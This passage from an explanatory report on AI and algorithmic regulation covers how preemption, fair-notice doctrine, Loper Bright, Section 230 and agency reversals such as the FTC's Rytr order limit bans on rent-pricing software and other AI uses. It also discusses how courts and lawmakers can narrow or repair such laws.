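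About thirty states forbid local rent control, so a landlord there could argue that a ban on rent software is a form of rent control. Berkeley's council anticipated this argument by writing that its ordinance does not regulate how much rent a landlord may charge. Morgan Lewis suggests that landlords consider challenging cities' authority to pass these bans, but such challenges don't always work. For example, a federal judge rejected the claim that state law overrode a New York City law shifting brokers' fees from tenants to landlords (Abrams, 2025).

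Congress can override state and city laws, and in 2025 some members tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed that proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to one. On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order did four main things:

- It told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court.
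- It threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.
- It asked the FCC and the FTC to consider whether federal rules or existing federal law could override some of them.
- It called for a bill to replace them with a national standard, while sparing state laws on child safety and a few other subjects.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but the task force needs a federal statute or a constitutional argument to win a case. One argument in the order is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California bar the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, even if the farm is in Iowa.

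States kept legislating after the order, and Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey all restricted personal pricing. RealPage, not the task force, got part of New York's rent statute blocked.

The main bills before Congress in December 2026 would not give the president the override of state laws he asked for. Transformer (2026), a publication on AI policy, compares three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a federal regulator for the most advanced AI but leave stronger state laws in place. None has passed, and later amendments could add an override.

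The EU's AI Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the act allows them. It allows stricter national laws on live face identification and on the protection of workers. France could therefore ban live face identification altogether, but would find it much harder to ban a type of shopping assistant that the act permits.

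### Limits on applying old law to new systems

A company sued under an old law may object that it lacked fair notice that the law applied. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's decisions against broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity because the agency had tightened its policy after the programs aired.

The objection that a company lacked fair notice often fails when the company had reason to expect trouble. When the FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham over weak computer security, Wyndham complained that the agency had never specified what security it required. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015 because, by the second of three hacks at the latest, Wyndham should have realized that a court might find its practices unfair. Rite Aid would have had trouble making the same argument because its cameras made so many obvious mistakes.

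Remedies can also be too vague. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to run a "reasonable" data security program, because a judge could not tell what would satisfy it. The five-year prohibition on Rite Aid's use of face recognition doesn't have that problem. An agency applying a broad standard may therefore need to issue an order that is close to a rule.

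Agencies also have less power than they once did to settle what old statutes mean. For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now have to find the best interpretation themselves. They may still find an agency's reasons persuasive, and they must respect a statute that gives the agency discretion.

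In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 statute in private lawsuits. This affects the FCC's ruling about AI voices, which interprets the same statute. The agency's reading of "artificial" will probably survive, since it fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But the case of a scammer who speaks through software that makes him sound like someone's grandson is harder, and judges in Ohio and Texas could now reach different conclusions about it. A declaratory ruling is therefore a less reliable substitute for a ban than it used to be.

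These decisions also limit the president's campaign against state AI laws. If the FCC or the FTC announces that an old federal statute overrides those laws, judges will not have to accept that reading either.

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, limits both routes. It generally prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a boy posts a fake nude picture of a classmate on a social network, she usually can't sue the network over it under state privacy law. If the network's own chatbot made the picture, Section 230 probably doesn't protect the network, because a company that helps create content is responsible for it. The Supreme Court has not decided that question.

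Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state and city laws, so state and city lawmakers can't avoid it by banning a named technology. They may be able to regulate a transaction instead of a post. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld Santa Monica's ban on processing bookings for unlicensed vacation rentals, because Airbnb and HomeAway could comply without removing any listings.

Section 230 immunity is also in tension with the platforms' free-speech argument. In 2024 an appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over a "blackout challenge" video after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting the challenge. The judges reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech, they are not information from someone else and so fall outside Section 230. Other courts have read the immunity more broadly. Still, a platform that persuades a judge that its feed is its own expression may lose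 some of its immunity.

Finally, an agency can reverse its own orders. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant, of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled under an order that barred it from selling a service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in 2025. That December the agency set the order aside, concluding that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

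The FTC's statute had not changed in the meantime. The agency could not have dropped its 2024 regulation against fake reviews so easily, because it would have had to propose the repeal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court could uphold. A new attorney general can also decline to enforce a ban, but tenants in San Francisco can sue without the City Attorney's help.

### What a defeat removes, and who can repair it

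If a judge finds a ban invalid on its face, everyone it covered may be free to ignore it. Courts often strike down only part of a law, however. Judges blocked three parts of California's law, including the one on likes, but left its main restrictions in force, partly because the legislature had included a severability clause, which preserves the rest of a law if a court strikes down part of it. Berkeley's ordinance has one too. Such a clause helps little if the main prohibition is the invalid part.

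When a claimant loses under general law, the statute remains, and later claimants can sue on better facts. But the precedent may protect many other companies. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests who had sued over pricing software that several Las Vegas hotels used. RealPage now quotes that decision in its case against New York. The hotel software did not pool competitors' private data, so renters can distinguish their own cases. But if the Supreme Court rejected the renters' theory, renters across the country would lose it at once, except where a state or city had its own law.

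Local lawmakers can repair a ban more quickly than state or federal lawmakers can. Berkeley's council approved the new text of its ban less than eight months after RealPage sued. New York would need both houses of its legislature and the governor to limit its definition to private data. After the Supreme Court restricted pay discrimination claims in *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), Congress took 20 months to reverse the decision, and did so only after a new president had been elected.

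A law that is amended quickly may still end up weaker, particularly if the city negotiates the changes with the company that sued. Berkeley avoided the cost of a trial, and RealPage got wording it could accept. Tenants, who were not part of those talks, waited about eight months longer for a narrower ban.
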